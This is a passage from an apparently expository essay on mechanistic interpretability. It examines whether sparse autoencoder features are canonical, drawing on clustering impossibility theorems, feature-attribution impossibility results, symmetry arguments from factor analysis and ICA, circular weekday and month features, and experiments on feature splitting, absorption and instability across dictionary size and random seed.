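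Groups now consist of points that share a direction, however far apart they are. With non-negative coefficients, one entry is enough to reconstruct 0, 0.25, 1 and 1.25 perfectly, since all four are multiples of 1. Shifting them to −0.625, −0.375, 0.375 and 0.625 leaves every distance unchanged, but reconstructing them perfectly takes two entries that point in opposite directions. The answer therefore depends on the position of zero as well as on the distances between points.

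An autoencoder with a learned offset can undo the shift. Distances determine a set of points up to shifts, rotations and reflections, so a method that treats all positions and directions alike uses only the information in the distances. If it also assigns each activation one entry, it is a clustering function and the theorem applies to it. But consistency is no longer an appealing requirement, because moving two members of a group closer together can move one of them off the direction they share.

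### The requirements for general dictionaries

Scale-invariance carries over easily to features. If we multiply all activations by a positive number, the directions should stay the same and the coefficients should be multiplied by the same number. This is reasonable because doubling a layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves the network's computation unchanged.

The usual sparse autoencoder loss is not scale-invariant. For an activation of strength s along one dictionary entry, the best coefficient u minimises (s − u)² + λu, which gives u = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 0.4 is left out of the description. If the units are halved and λ stays at 1, the same feature has strength 0.8 and gets a coefficient of 0.3. The units matter because the penalty grows in proportion to the activations while the squared error grows with their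 square, so λ has the same units as the activations.

Designs that fix the dictionary size M and the description length K, and then minimise only the squared error, avoid the problem. A change of units multiplies every dictionary's error by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The user has to supply M and K, much as Zadeh and Ben-David's users have to supply the number of clusters. Leaving M unlimited does not solve this for the usual loss. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that widening the dictionary refines its categories until every ray of data (a set of activations that are positive multiples of one another) has its own entry. The objective itself favours this result in the limit, so it is not caused by poor training.

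Richness is less convincing as a general requirement. A dictionary with two identical entries, for example, describes the same activation in many ways, and a method loses nothing by never returning it. Peng and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a dictionary B satisfy ‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed positive γ and every v with at most 2K nonzero coordinates, so that no combination of up to 2K entries can nearly cancel out.

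But a method should at least be able to return any structure that a network might plausibly have, and the usual loss rules one out. Dorrell proves that in an optimal dictionary, no feature turns on only while another is active. Suppose a network has a direction for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols) and a perpendicular one for digits within base64. On such digits, as with the blue square, one entry along the sum of the two directions incurs a smaller penalty than two separate entries, and the base64 entry can then stay off. The loss therefore favours separate features for "digits in base64" and "other base64", even if the network also represents base64 as a whole. Dorrell concludes that such splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

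Consistency is the hardest condition to translate, because Kleinberg's version refers to pairs of points in the same cluster and in different clusters. Some of the changes in distance he allows are impossible for activations. If three points in a cluster are all 1 apart, he allows two of the distances to shrink to 0.1 while the third stays at 1, but no three points in space can have those distances. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) notes that his transformation can produce distances that are impossible in Euclidean space, even for data with wide gaps between clusters.

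Kłopotek and Kłopotek proposed a replacement called centric consistency, which requires the clustering to stay the same when the points of a cluster move towards its centre. They showed that k-means satisfies it. The natural version for dictionaries requires the dictionary to stay the same when every activation moves the same fraction of the way towards its reconstruction, which improves the dictionary's fit without changing any coefficient.

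For fixed M and K, the dictionary with the least squared error passes this test. Join all the activations into one long vector X, and let Y be the reconstruction, which is the closest to X that any permitted dictionary can produce. Let X′ lie on the straight line between them. If some other permitted reconstruction Z were closer to X′ than Y is, then

‖X − Z‖ ≤ ‖X − X′‖ + ‖X′ − Z‖ < ‖X − X′‖ + ‖X′ − Y‖ = ‖X − Y‖,

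so Z would also have been closer to X, which is a contradiction.

The same method is rich among dictionaries of the given size that meet Peng and colleagues' condition. Any such dictionary exactly fits sufficiently varied activations built from it, and earlier work that they cite proves that no other dictionary with the same M and K does. All three translated requirements are therefore compatible once M and K are fixed.

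A stronger translation would be less reasonable. Suppose a dictionary has entries for "blue" and "square", and we remove every input that contains only one of the two. The old entries still describe all the remaining inputs, but a single entry for "blue square" does too. Requiring a method to keep the old entries would mean disregarding this change in the data. Peng and colleagues rule out such data for the same reason, by assuming that for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other.

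### Why the conflict does not carry over

Kleinberg's contradiction arises because a partition cannot contain both a coarse grouping and a finer one, whereas a dictionary can, since an activation may use several entries. The four points in the example are the sums of the subsets of {0.25, 1}, so a dictionary with entries 0.25 and 1 rebuilds all four without error if each point may use neither, one or both entries with coefficient 1. The entry 1 separates the pairs, and the entry 0.25 separates the members of each pair. The penalty λ still determines whether the finer entry is worth adding, since that entry reduces the error by only 3/32, but adding it does not remove the coarse one.

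Peng and colleagues found this contrast in activations from two models that turn text into vectors. As they increased the number of k-means clusters, every cluster became smaller, whereas larger sparse autoencoders kept about as many broad features as smaller ones and added more narrow ones. This is good evidence that autoencoders don't simply behave like clustering with more groups, but it doesn't show whether the broad features are the network's own.

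A clustering method also has no information about how the groups will be used, but in a network the later layers show this. Suppose the next layer computes 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75) from the four points. The result is 0 for the first two and 1 for the others, so the network uses the division into pairs and discards the differences within them. Doubling the activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves the result unchanged. The thresholds in the next layer supply the length scale that the distances lacked. But another neuron might respond to the differences within pairs. The network would then use both levels of grouping, and there would be no reason to choose between them.

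A hierarchy of features could also include both levels. But Kuroda and colleagues' many incompatible clustering methods suggest that removing the contradiction does not make the answer unique.

### Published results for features and circuits

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove the closest published result for features, which they call an identifiability impossibility. They show that for some dictionary, any continuous encoder that uses at most k entries per input, activates every entry on some inputs and keeps the reconstruction error within a given tolerance has an equally accurate alternative. The alternative is also continuous, but it uses a different set of entries on a positive fraction of inputs.

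For example, suppose a dictionary in the plane includes the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) is 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, but it is also 1 times the first plus √2 times the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two entries. People who agree on a dictionary can therefore still disagree about which features are active. The theorem concerns only some dictionaries, and Nelson and colleagues go on to prove that the coefficients are nearly unique when the combinations of entries that occur in the data are sufficiently distinct.

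Researchers have similar results for circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under assumptions about local linearity, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit has different interpretations at different levels of abstraction, including the trivial one in which the circuit is its own interpretation. These results show that circuits and their interpretations are not unique, whereas Kleinberg's theorem shows that no clustering method meets all of the theorem's requirements.

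*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms for testing whether a given interpretation matches a network. For example, they limit how much error each component of the interpretation may introduce. Researchers can check these axioms statistically, and use them, like Ackerman and Ben-David's quality measures, to assess a proposed answer rather than to select one. The axioms therefore don't lead to the kind of conflict Kleinberg found.

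### Impossibility theorems for input attribution

The best-developed impossibility results in interpretability concern a related problem, feature attribution. Feature attribution assigns each input feature, such as an applicant's income or a pixel, a number for its contribution to a model's output. These features are parts of the input that people have already chosen, not directions inside the network.

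In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that satisfy two axioms. Here f is the model, x is the input to explain, and μ is a baseline, a distribution of comparison inputs that may be a single point.

- Completeness: the attributions of all features add up to f(x) minus the average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, the attribution of a feature is the one its own function would receive alone.

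Two popular methods satisfy both. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, and SHAP averages a feature's effect over subsets of the other features.

Users often want to know about local effects, such as whether raising an applicant's income a little would raise the output. For a model with one feature at x = 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). This is 1 for f(x) = x. It is also 1 for f(x) = 4x − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. The attributions are the same, but increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

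The same argument works in general. If a model's output is a function g of feature j alone, the two axioms together fix the attribution as g(xⱼ) minus the average of g over the baseline. We can leave g unchanged near xⱼ and alter it further away to give the average any value. This requires the baseline to have some weight outside the neighbourhood of xⱼ, and the class of models to include the altered function. ReLU networks meet the second condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function. So any behaviour near xⱼ can occur with any attribution.

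Suppose a user applies a rule that takes the attribution and rejects the hypothesis "the output is increasing" with probability h. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its worst case over all permitted models. Take an increasing and a decreasing model with the same attribution, and therefore the same h. The rule is correct with probability 1 − h for the increasing model and h for the decreasing one. Its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model therefore add up to at most 1, which a user could achieve by tossing a coin without looking at the model.

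The worst case might be rare among trained networks, just as Kleinberg's contradictory distances might be rare in real data. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature and which way to change that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as taking the gradient, did better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets.

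The theorem has limits. Common attribution methods correctly identify a feature's effect in linear models, and the gradient does so for sufficiently small changes. A user can also detect effects by querying the model repeatedly. If the output cannot change faster than the feature does, the paper's formula implies that five random evaluations have a 92% chance of detecting a change of at least 0.01 within a range of 0.05, with no false alarms. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 evaluations. The model's behaviour can therefore be detected, but a complete and linear attribution is the wrong summary of it.

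A similar argument applies to dictionaries. Suppose two networks have identical early layers but different later ones. Their activations at the last shared layer are the same, so any method that learns a dictionary from those activations alone returns the same dictionary for both. One network may use an entry that the other ignores, and no rule based on the dictionary can distinguish the two cases. Accurate reconstruction does not solve this problem, just as completeness does not solve it for attribution. To find out whether a network uses an entry, a researcher has to examine the later layers or change the entry and observe the output, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script.

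In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe Bilodeau and colleagues' result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP has both properties. Their own theorem is that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to the trained model, stable under retraining and complete, which here means that it orders every pair of features. One training run may produce a model that relies more on the first of two correlated features, and another an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking would then reverse between runs, so it would not be stable, and completeness rules out ranking the two features as tied. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

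Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking stable again, but the averaged ranking contains ties. This conflict arises between different models, so it does not show that one fixed network lacks a canonical decomposition. The argument would apply to a single network if equally good dictionaries for its activations disagreed. No rule could then match each dictionary, give the same answer for all of them, and decide every case. A rule that left some cases undecided could report only the entries the dictionaries share, much as the averaged ranking leaves some items tied.

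## Symmetry and the choice of axes

When the activations have a symmetry, more than one dictionary will always describe them equally well. Suppose the activations form a round Gaussian cloud in a plane. If a method returns two perpendicular axes for this cloud, the same axes turned by ten degrees describe it just as well. This is the simplest argument that a canonical decomposition can be impossible, and statisticians have known a version of it since at least the 1950s.

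### The equivariance argument

Let F(X) be the set of directions that a method returns for a distribution of activations X, and let RX be the same distribution after a rotation R. The method is equivariant if F(RX) = RF(X), meaning that rotating the data rotates the returned directions in the same way. Without this property, the directions would depend on the coordinates used to record the data.

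Now suppose that R is a symmetry of the data, meaning that RX and X are the same distribution. Then

F(X) = F(RX) = RF(X),

so R must leave the answer unchanged too. For the round cloud, every rotation is a symmetry. But a small enough rotation changes any finite, non-empty set of directions, because it moves each direction into a gap between the old ones. An equivariant method can therefore return no directions for the cloud, or all of them, but never two axes.

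The plane itself passes the test because rotations within the plane leave it unchanged. If the cloud lies in a plane inside a much larger activation space, an equivariant method can return that plane. A subspace can therefore be canonical even when it has no canonical basis.

Methods still return axes when the data distribution is rotationally symmetric. A finite sample is never perfectly symmetric, so principal component analysis finds a direction of slightly greater variance, but a new sample gives a different direction, with every orientation equally likely. Rotating the activations and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the coefficients, so every rotation of the best dictionary for a symmetric distribution is equally good. The random starting weights can then determine which one training finds.

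Symmetry can rule out some choices of axes without determining which of the remaining ones to use. When points are spread evenly over a square, every symmetry maps the pair of axes parallel to the sides onto itself, and does the same to the pair of diagonals. Choosing between the two pairs requires another criterion, such as statistical independence. Independence favors the axes parallel to the sides, because a point's position along one side gives no information about its position along the other, whereas a point far out along one diagonal must be near the middle of the other.

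### Factor rotation and independent components

The problem first became controversial in psychology. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of students who take an exam with many questions. A psychologist summarises each student's answers x by two numbers z, called factors, so that x is approximately Az for some matrix A. The psychologist may then want to call one factor linguistic intelligence and the other logical-mathematical intelligence. But for any rotation R,

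Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz).

If the factors are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the rotated factors Rz have the same distribution as z, and the matrix ARᵀ fits the exam results exactly as well as A. The results therefore determine a plane of abilities but not the two named axes in it. Anderson and Rubin formalised this objection in 1956.

Psychologists went on rotating factors anyway, because some rotations made the factors much easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng argue that the psychologists were right, since real factors are seldom Gaussian. They rely on Maxwell's 1860 theorem that independent variables have a rotationally symmetric distribution only if they are Gaussian. In two dimensions, independence makes the logarithm of the density a function of x plus a function of y, and symmetry makes it a function of x² + y² alone. It can be both only if it is linear in x² + y², which makes the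 density Gaussian.

The most popular rotation method, Varimax, uses the fourth powers of the factors to find the right axes. The relevant quantity is the kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean divided by the square of its variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Take two independent factors with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ. After a rotation by an angle θ, their average fourth powers add up to

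6 + 2(κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

Varimax maximises this sum. The last bracket equals 1 at the original axes and falls to ½ at 45 degrees, so Varimax recovers the original axes if κ is above 3. If κ is exactly 3, the sum is the same for every angle. If κ is below 3, Varimax returns the diagonals, which are 45 degrees from the original axes, the largest possible error.

Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable has a kurtosis above 3 if it is sparse enough to be zero more than five-sixths of the time. A feature that equals 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise has a kurtosis of about 98. They also show the effect of sparsity in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, each represented by which of about 100,000 words it contains. Plots of the principal components show streaks radiating from the centre at odd angles rather than a round cloud, so Varimax can rotate the streaks onto the axes.

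Near the Gaussian case, the axes exist but are hard to find. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size sufficient to recover the rotation, and this size grows like 1/(κ − 3)² as the kurtosis κ approaches 3. Whether a smaller sample would be enough is unknown.

Independent component analysis (ICA) generalises this idea. It assumes that the data are x = As, where the sources s are independent and the mixing matrix A is unknown. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents it as an extension of principal component analysis, which can only make components uncorrelated. Once the data have been rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance in every direction, only a rotation remains unknown. A theorem by Darmois and Skitovich states that if two different weighted sums of independent variables are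 themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* recounts that Comon used this theorem to resolve the unknown rotation, showing that the data determine A except for the order and scale of its columns.

The result allows at most one Gaussian source. If exactly two of ten sources are Gaussian, the data still determine the other eight directions, but only the plane spanned by the Gaussian pair. A decomposition can therefore be canonical in some parts and not in others.

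Comon's theorem does not apply directly to a language model. It assumes at least as many dimensions as sources, but a model with superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. It also assumes that the sources are independent, but features can be correlated. For example, a headline about Djokovic is very likely to be about tennis. Uniqueness proofs based on sparsity relax both assumptions.

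### Nonlinear mixing

ICA also depends on linear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing can be an arbitrary nonlinear function, the data do not in general determine the sources. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar theorem about disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as the colour of an object in an image, changes only one coordinate.

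Let z be a list of at least two independent factors with a probability density. Locatello and colleagues construct a function f that mixes all the factors and yet leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian. The factors now form a round Gaussian cloud.
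3. Apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. The cloud looks the same, but each new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

For example, suppose two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is by 45 degrees. The point (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 1.28) in Gaussian values, (−0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and (0.18, 0.82) when converted back to uniform values. Changing only the first factor, from 0.5 to 0.9, changes both new coordinates, giving (0.50, 0.97). The new coordinates are still independent and uniform.

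Any images that can be generated from z can also be generated, with the same frequencies, from f(z) by inverting f first. A method that learns from the images alone must therefore return the same representation whether the images came from z or f(z). If that representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z). Since the rotation in step 3 is arbitrary, there are infinitely many such functions f.

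The argument about the round cloud also applies to distributions that are not round. A square has few rotational symmetries, but it has infinitely many nonlinear ones, because a nonlinear change of coordinates turns it into a Gaussian cloud, which can be rotated by any angle. ICA rules out these nonlinear symmetries by forbidding nonlinear functions. In interpretability, the linear representation hypothesis rules them out, so evidence against the hypothesis also weakens the case for uniqueness.

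Extra information about the sources can restore uniqueness even when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner proposed using an auxiliary variable, such as time or a class label, on which the sources' distributions depend. To see why this helps in a linear example, suppose that two independent Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the morning, but one has variance 4 in the evening. The morning data form a round cloud, so any pair of perpendicular axes gives uncorrelated coordinates. The evening data form an ellipse, and only its axes give uncorrelated coordinates at both times.

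The theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, so learning methods might still find the right factors in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true factors. The six methods therefore could not reliably find the right factors from the structure in these datasets, although other methods might exploit it better.

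### Rotating a transformer

A transformer's architecture has a rotational symmetry of its own. A transformer's running vector for each token is called the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation for now, an attention head or MLP reads from this vector x through one matrix and writes to it through another:

x → x + W_write g(W_read x),

where g is whatever the component computes in between. Choose any rotation Q of the residual stream, and replace W_write with QW_write and W_read with W_readQᵀ. If the incoming vector is now Qx, the component produces

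Qx + QW_write g(W_readQᵀQx) = Q(x + W_write g(W_read x)),

because QᵀQ is the identity. The new residual stream is the old one rotated by Q. An engineer who also rotates the initial token vectors and the matrix that reads off the final predictions gets a network with different weights that computes exactly the same function. (An attention head reads the vectors of several tokens, but Q cancels in the same way.)

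Without normalisation, the argument works for any invertible matrix M in place of Q, with M⁻¹ in the read weights, so even the angle between two feature directions would be a matter of convention. Most transformers, however, normalise x before reading it. RMS normalisation divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the length of x, so rotations still leave the function unchanged but stretches do not. Learned scale factors for individual coordinates make no difference, since one can merge them into W_read first. Layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so only rotations that preserve this direction leave the function unchanged.

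Inside an MLP, the nonlinearity breaks the symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The neurons therefore form a privileged basis, meaning that applying the ReLU along rotated axes generally gives a different result. This does not make each neuron a feature, since neurons can be polysemantic.

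Training can also favour particular coordinates of the residual stream, even though the network's architecture treats rotated coordinates alike. Plain gradient descent is equivariant, since rotating the weights rotates the gradient with them. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, is not equivariant because it divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. Its first step has roughly the same size in every coordinate with a nonzero gradient. For the gradient (1, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0.71, 0.71) and the step is proportional to (1, 1), which is longer by a factor of √2.

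*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privileged bases hypothesis" for the claim that networks use neurons to encode information. The paper describes most of the evidence for this claim as indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is weaker, because it allows information to be encoded in any subspace and treats neurons as a special case.

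The rotational symmetry of the residual stream does not by itself prevent features from being canonical. Rotating the network also rotates the feature directions, and an equivariant method finds the rotated directions. The symmetry is a reason to require equivariance, at least in the residual stream, because the choice of coordinates there is largely arbitrary. Features fail to be unique only if the activations and the weights that read them share a symmetry. Even isotropic Gaussian activations have a preferred axis if the next layer reads only one direction.

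### Days of the week on a circle

Some activations do have an approximate symmetry of their own. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates divide into two groups that are statistically independent or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this way, and breeds of dog might never occur together. Points around a circle are irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, a first coordinate close to 1 forces the second to be close to 0, whichever axes one chooses.

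A round Gaussian cloud is reducible under this definition because its coordinates are independent. They are independent for every pair of perpendicular axes, so a feature can be reducible without having canonical parts.

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, and found the circle of weekdays in GPT-2, along with circles for the months and the years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups on their measures of irreducibility. They then tested whether larger models use such circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They moved the model's point on the circle to the position of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this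 shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. At other positions in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that Mistral uses the plane as a unit, although it doesn't rule out a special role for some directions within it.

If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, a seventh of a turn (about 51 degrees) moves each day to the next and leaves the set of points unchanged. An equivariant method must return a set of directions with the same symmetry. Seven directions, one for each day, have this symmetry, but two perpendicular axes do not, because the turn moves them to new positions. The number of directions must be a multiple of seven, since repeating the turn carries any direction through seven different positions before it returns. However, any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the condition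 that Peng and colleagues impose on dictionaries if an input may use two or more entries.

Real weekdays are not perfectly symmetric, so a method could still single out two axes, but the choice would be fragile. Seven equally spaced, equally frequent points have the same variance in every direction. If one day is slightly more frequent than the others, the first principal component points along that day's direction. The data then determine the axes, but a tiny change in the text that makes Tuesday the most frequent day instead of Monday turns them by about 51 degrees.

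### Why the circles arise

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to the text itself. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Simple word-embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from such co-occurrences, represent the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the dependence on distance is exact, these patterns are waves. Number the months m from 0 to 11. The slowest waves give month m the coordinates

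a cos(2πm/12) and a sin(2πm/12),

which place the months on a circle of radius a. Faster waves add further circles in other planes.

Moving every month forward by one leaves the statistics unchanged but rotates the circle of months by 30 degrees, which mixes the cosine with the sine. The two waves must therefore be equally strong, so the statistics determine their plane but not its axes. Historical years do not wrap around, so each wave has its own strength and the principal components are unique except for sign. However, each component rises and falls along the timeline and need not match any property that a person would name.

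The theory concerns word embeddings, but its predictions also match the activations of large language models. The geometry does not depend only on direct co-occurrences. It largely persisted when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to other symmetries. The embedding divides into blocks. The symmetry maps each block to itself, and no block contains a smaller one with this property. For the months, the blocks are mostly planes. For stars and other objects in the sky, the symmetries are the rotations of a sphere, and the blocks have three, five, seven and more dimensions. Storan and colleagues found the first three of these blocks, in the predicted order, in the activations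 of five of the seven language models they examined.

They also studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing or inverting a chord roughly preserves how often it occurs near others, and averaging over these changes still accounts for 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence table. The predicted positions of the chords matched the learned ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but only after the researchers rotated the prediction to fit. The theory can't predict that rotation, because the statistics determine the embedding only up to an orthogonal transformation.

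### Several valid bases

A sparse autoencoder has to describe such a circle with individual directions. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on it with non-negative coefficients, using at most two directions at a time. Rotating all three by the same angle also works, as does using seven equally spaced directions.

The sparsity penalty favours one of these options only in some cases. If the activations for the seven days lie exactly at seven points, the usual penalty is lowest, among dictionaries that rebuild them perfectly, when one entry points at each day. A dictionary with seven entries therefore has a unique best arrangement. But the hues of the colour wheel vary continuously. If they are spread evenly around a circle, every rotation of the best dictionary is equally good, however many entries it has. Weekdays may also be partly continuous, since Engels and colleagues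 found that Mistral places "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways for an autoencoder to represent a manifold, their term for a curved, low-dimensional structure such as a circle or helix. The autoencoder can capture the manifold with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the space around it, or tile the manifold with latents that each respond to one region. They argue that two training runs can produce different but equally valid dictionaries because many bases and tilings fit the same manifold.

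In practice, autoencoders of five designs trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B mixed the two strategies. To reconstruct a manifold well, they needed many more latents than it had dimensions, and most of these latents responded to overlapping regions. For historical years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the autoencoders with one another. The latents' directions matched only weakly, but their responses to inputs from a single manifold matched closely. They conclude that autoencoders share the geometry but not the individual features. The close match in responses is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any autoencoder that reconstructs the activations accurately must preserve their geometry. Still, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across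 random seeds, in which individual latents vary but subspaces recur.

Reporting subspaces instead of directions requires a way to decide which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but this method failed to separate latents for colours, days and temperatures when Bhalla and colleagues tried it. Grouping latents that tend to be active together worked better and also revealed a manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Yet Bhalla and colleagues consider even this method unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing. A division into subspaces is also not always unique. For example, a round Gaussian cloud in four dimensions has no preferred planes, just as one in two dimensions has no preferred axes.

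## What sparse autoencoders find when size or seed changes

If a network has canonical features and sparse autoencoders recover them, the results should depend little on the autoencoder's setup. A larger dictionary should add features without losing or mixing those that a smaller one found, and two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should agree. Experiments have contradicted both expectations. These failures do not settle whether the network has canonical features, because an autoencoder can miss features that the network has.

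### Adding latents to a small dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders with dictionaries that double in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They also used two public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately. For GPT-2, the mean squared error falls from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest, while the average number of active latents rises only from about 35 to 44. The improvement could come from describing the same features in more detail, or from features that the smaller dictionaries lack.

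To separate the two, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between each latent's direction and every direction in the smaller dictionary. They classed a latent as novel if its best match was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma), and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. Adding a novel latent usually reduced the smaller dictionary's error. Adding a reconstruction latent tended to increase the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice, so they instead swapped these latents in for the similar ones already there. By adding novel latents and swapping in the rest, they moved in stages from 768 latents to 12,288, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

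The 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's is 0.29 higher. The same pattern holds on average for the 657 latents in the larger dictionary that have no close match in the smaller one.

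This is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. A complete dictionary may be possible, but the experiments don't indicate how large it would have to be, because the error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggested that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, an autoencoder trained on another autoencoder's dictionary, in this case the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four for each direction. It explained 55.47% of the variance of the directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions, so the latents share a lot of structure.

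Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein combines meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system combines meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To test the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents therefore contain some information about the latent, though one or two good ones may be enough to pass this test.

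The meta-latents also resembled latents from an ordinary 3,072-latent autoencoder. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. Many latents in large dictionaries are therefore approximately sums of latents from smaller dictionaries.

This is evidence against atomicity only for the latents of the large dictionary. The meta-latents come from the same kind of training, with a size the researchers chose, so there is no reason to think they are atomic either. The decomposition also leaves almost half of the variance unexplained. The remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, which a model must represent somehow to output correct facts about Einstein.

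### Splitting, composition and absorption

In the example with three colours and three shapes, a sparse autoencoder could use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the nine because each input then activates one latent instead of two. Using one latent to represent several features together is called composition.

The change can also happen one latent at a time. Suppose the six-latent dictionary gains a seventh latent for "blue square". Using this latent alone now gives the lowest penalty for a blue square, so the "blue" and "square" latents stay off. The "blue" latent still appears to detect blue things, but it misses blue squares. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call such a gap feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. If the dictionary also gains latents for blue circles and blue triangles, the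 original "blue" latent never activates, and blue has split into three narrower latents. If all nine combinations are equally common, each new composite latent lowers the average penalty by about 0.065, so every step improves the objective.

Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption can occur even when a dictionary has the right number of latents. They built activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features activated independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made the second feature active only when the first was. The first latent now stayed off whenever the second feature was active, and the second latent pointed along the sum of the two features.

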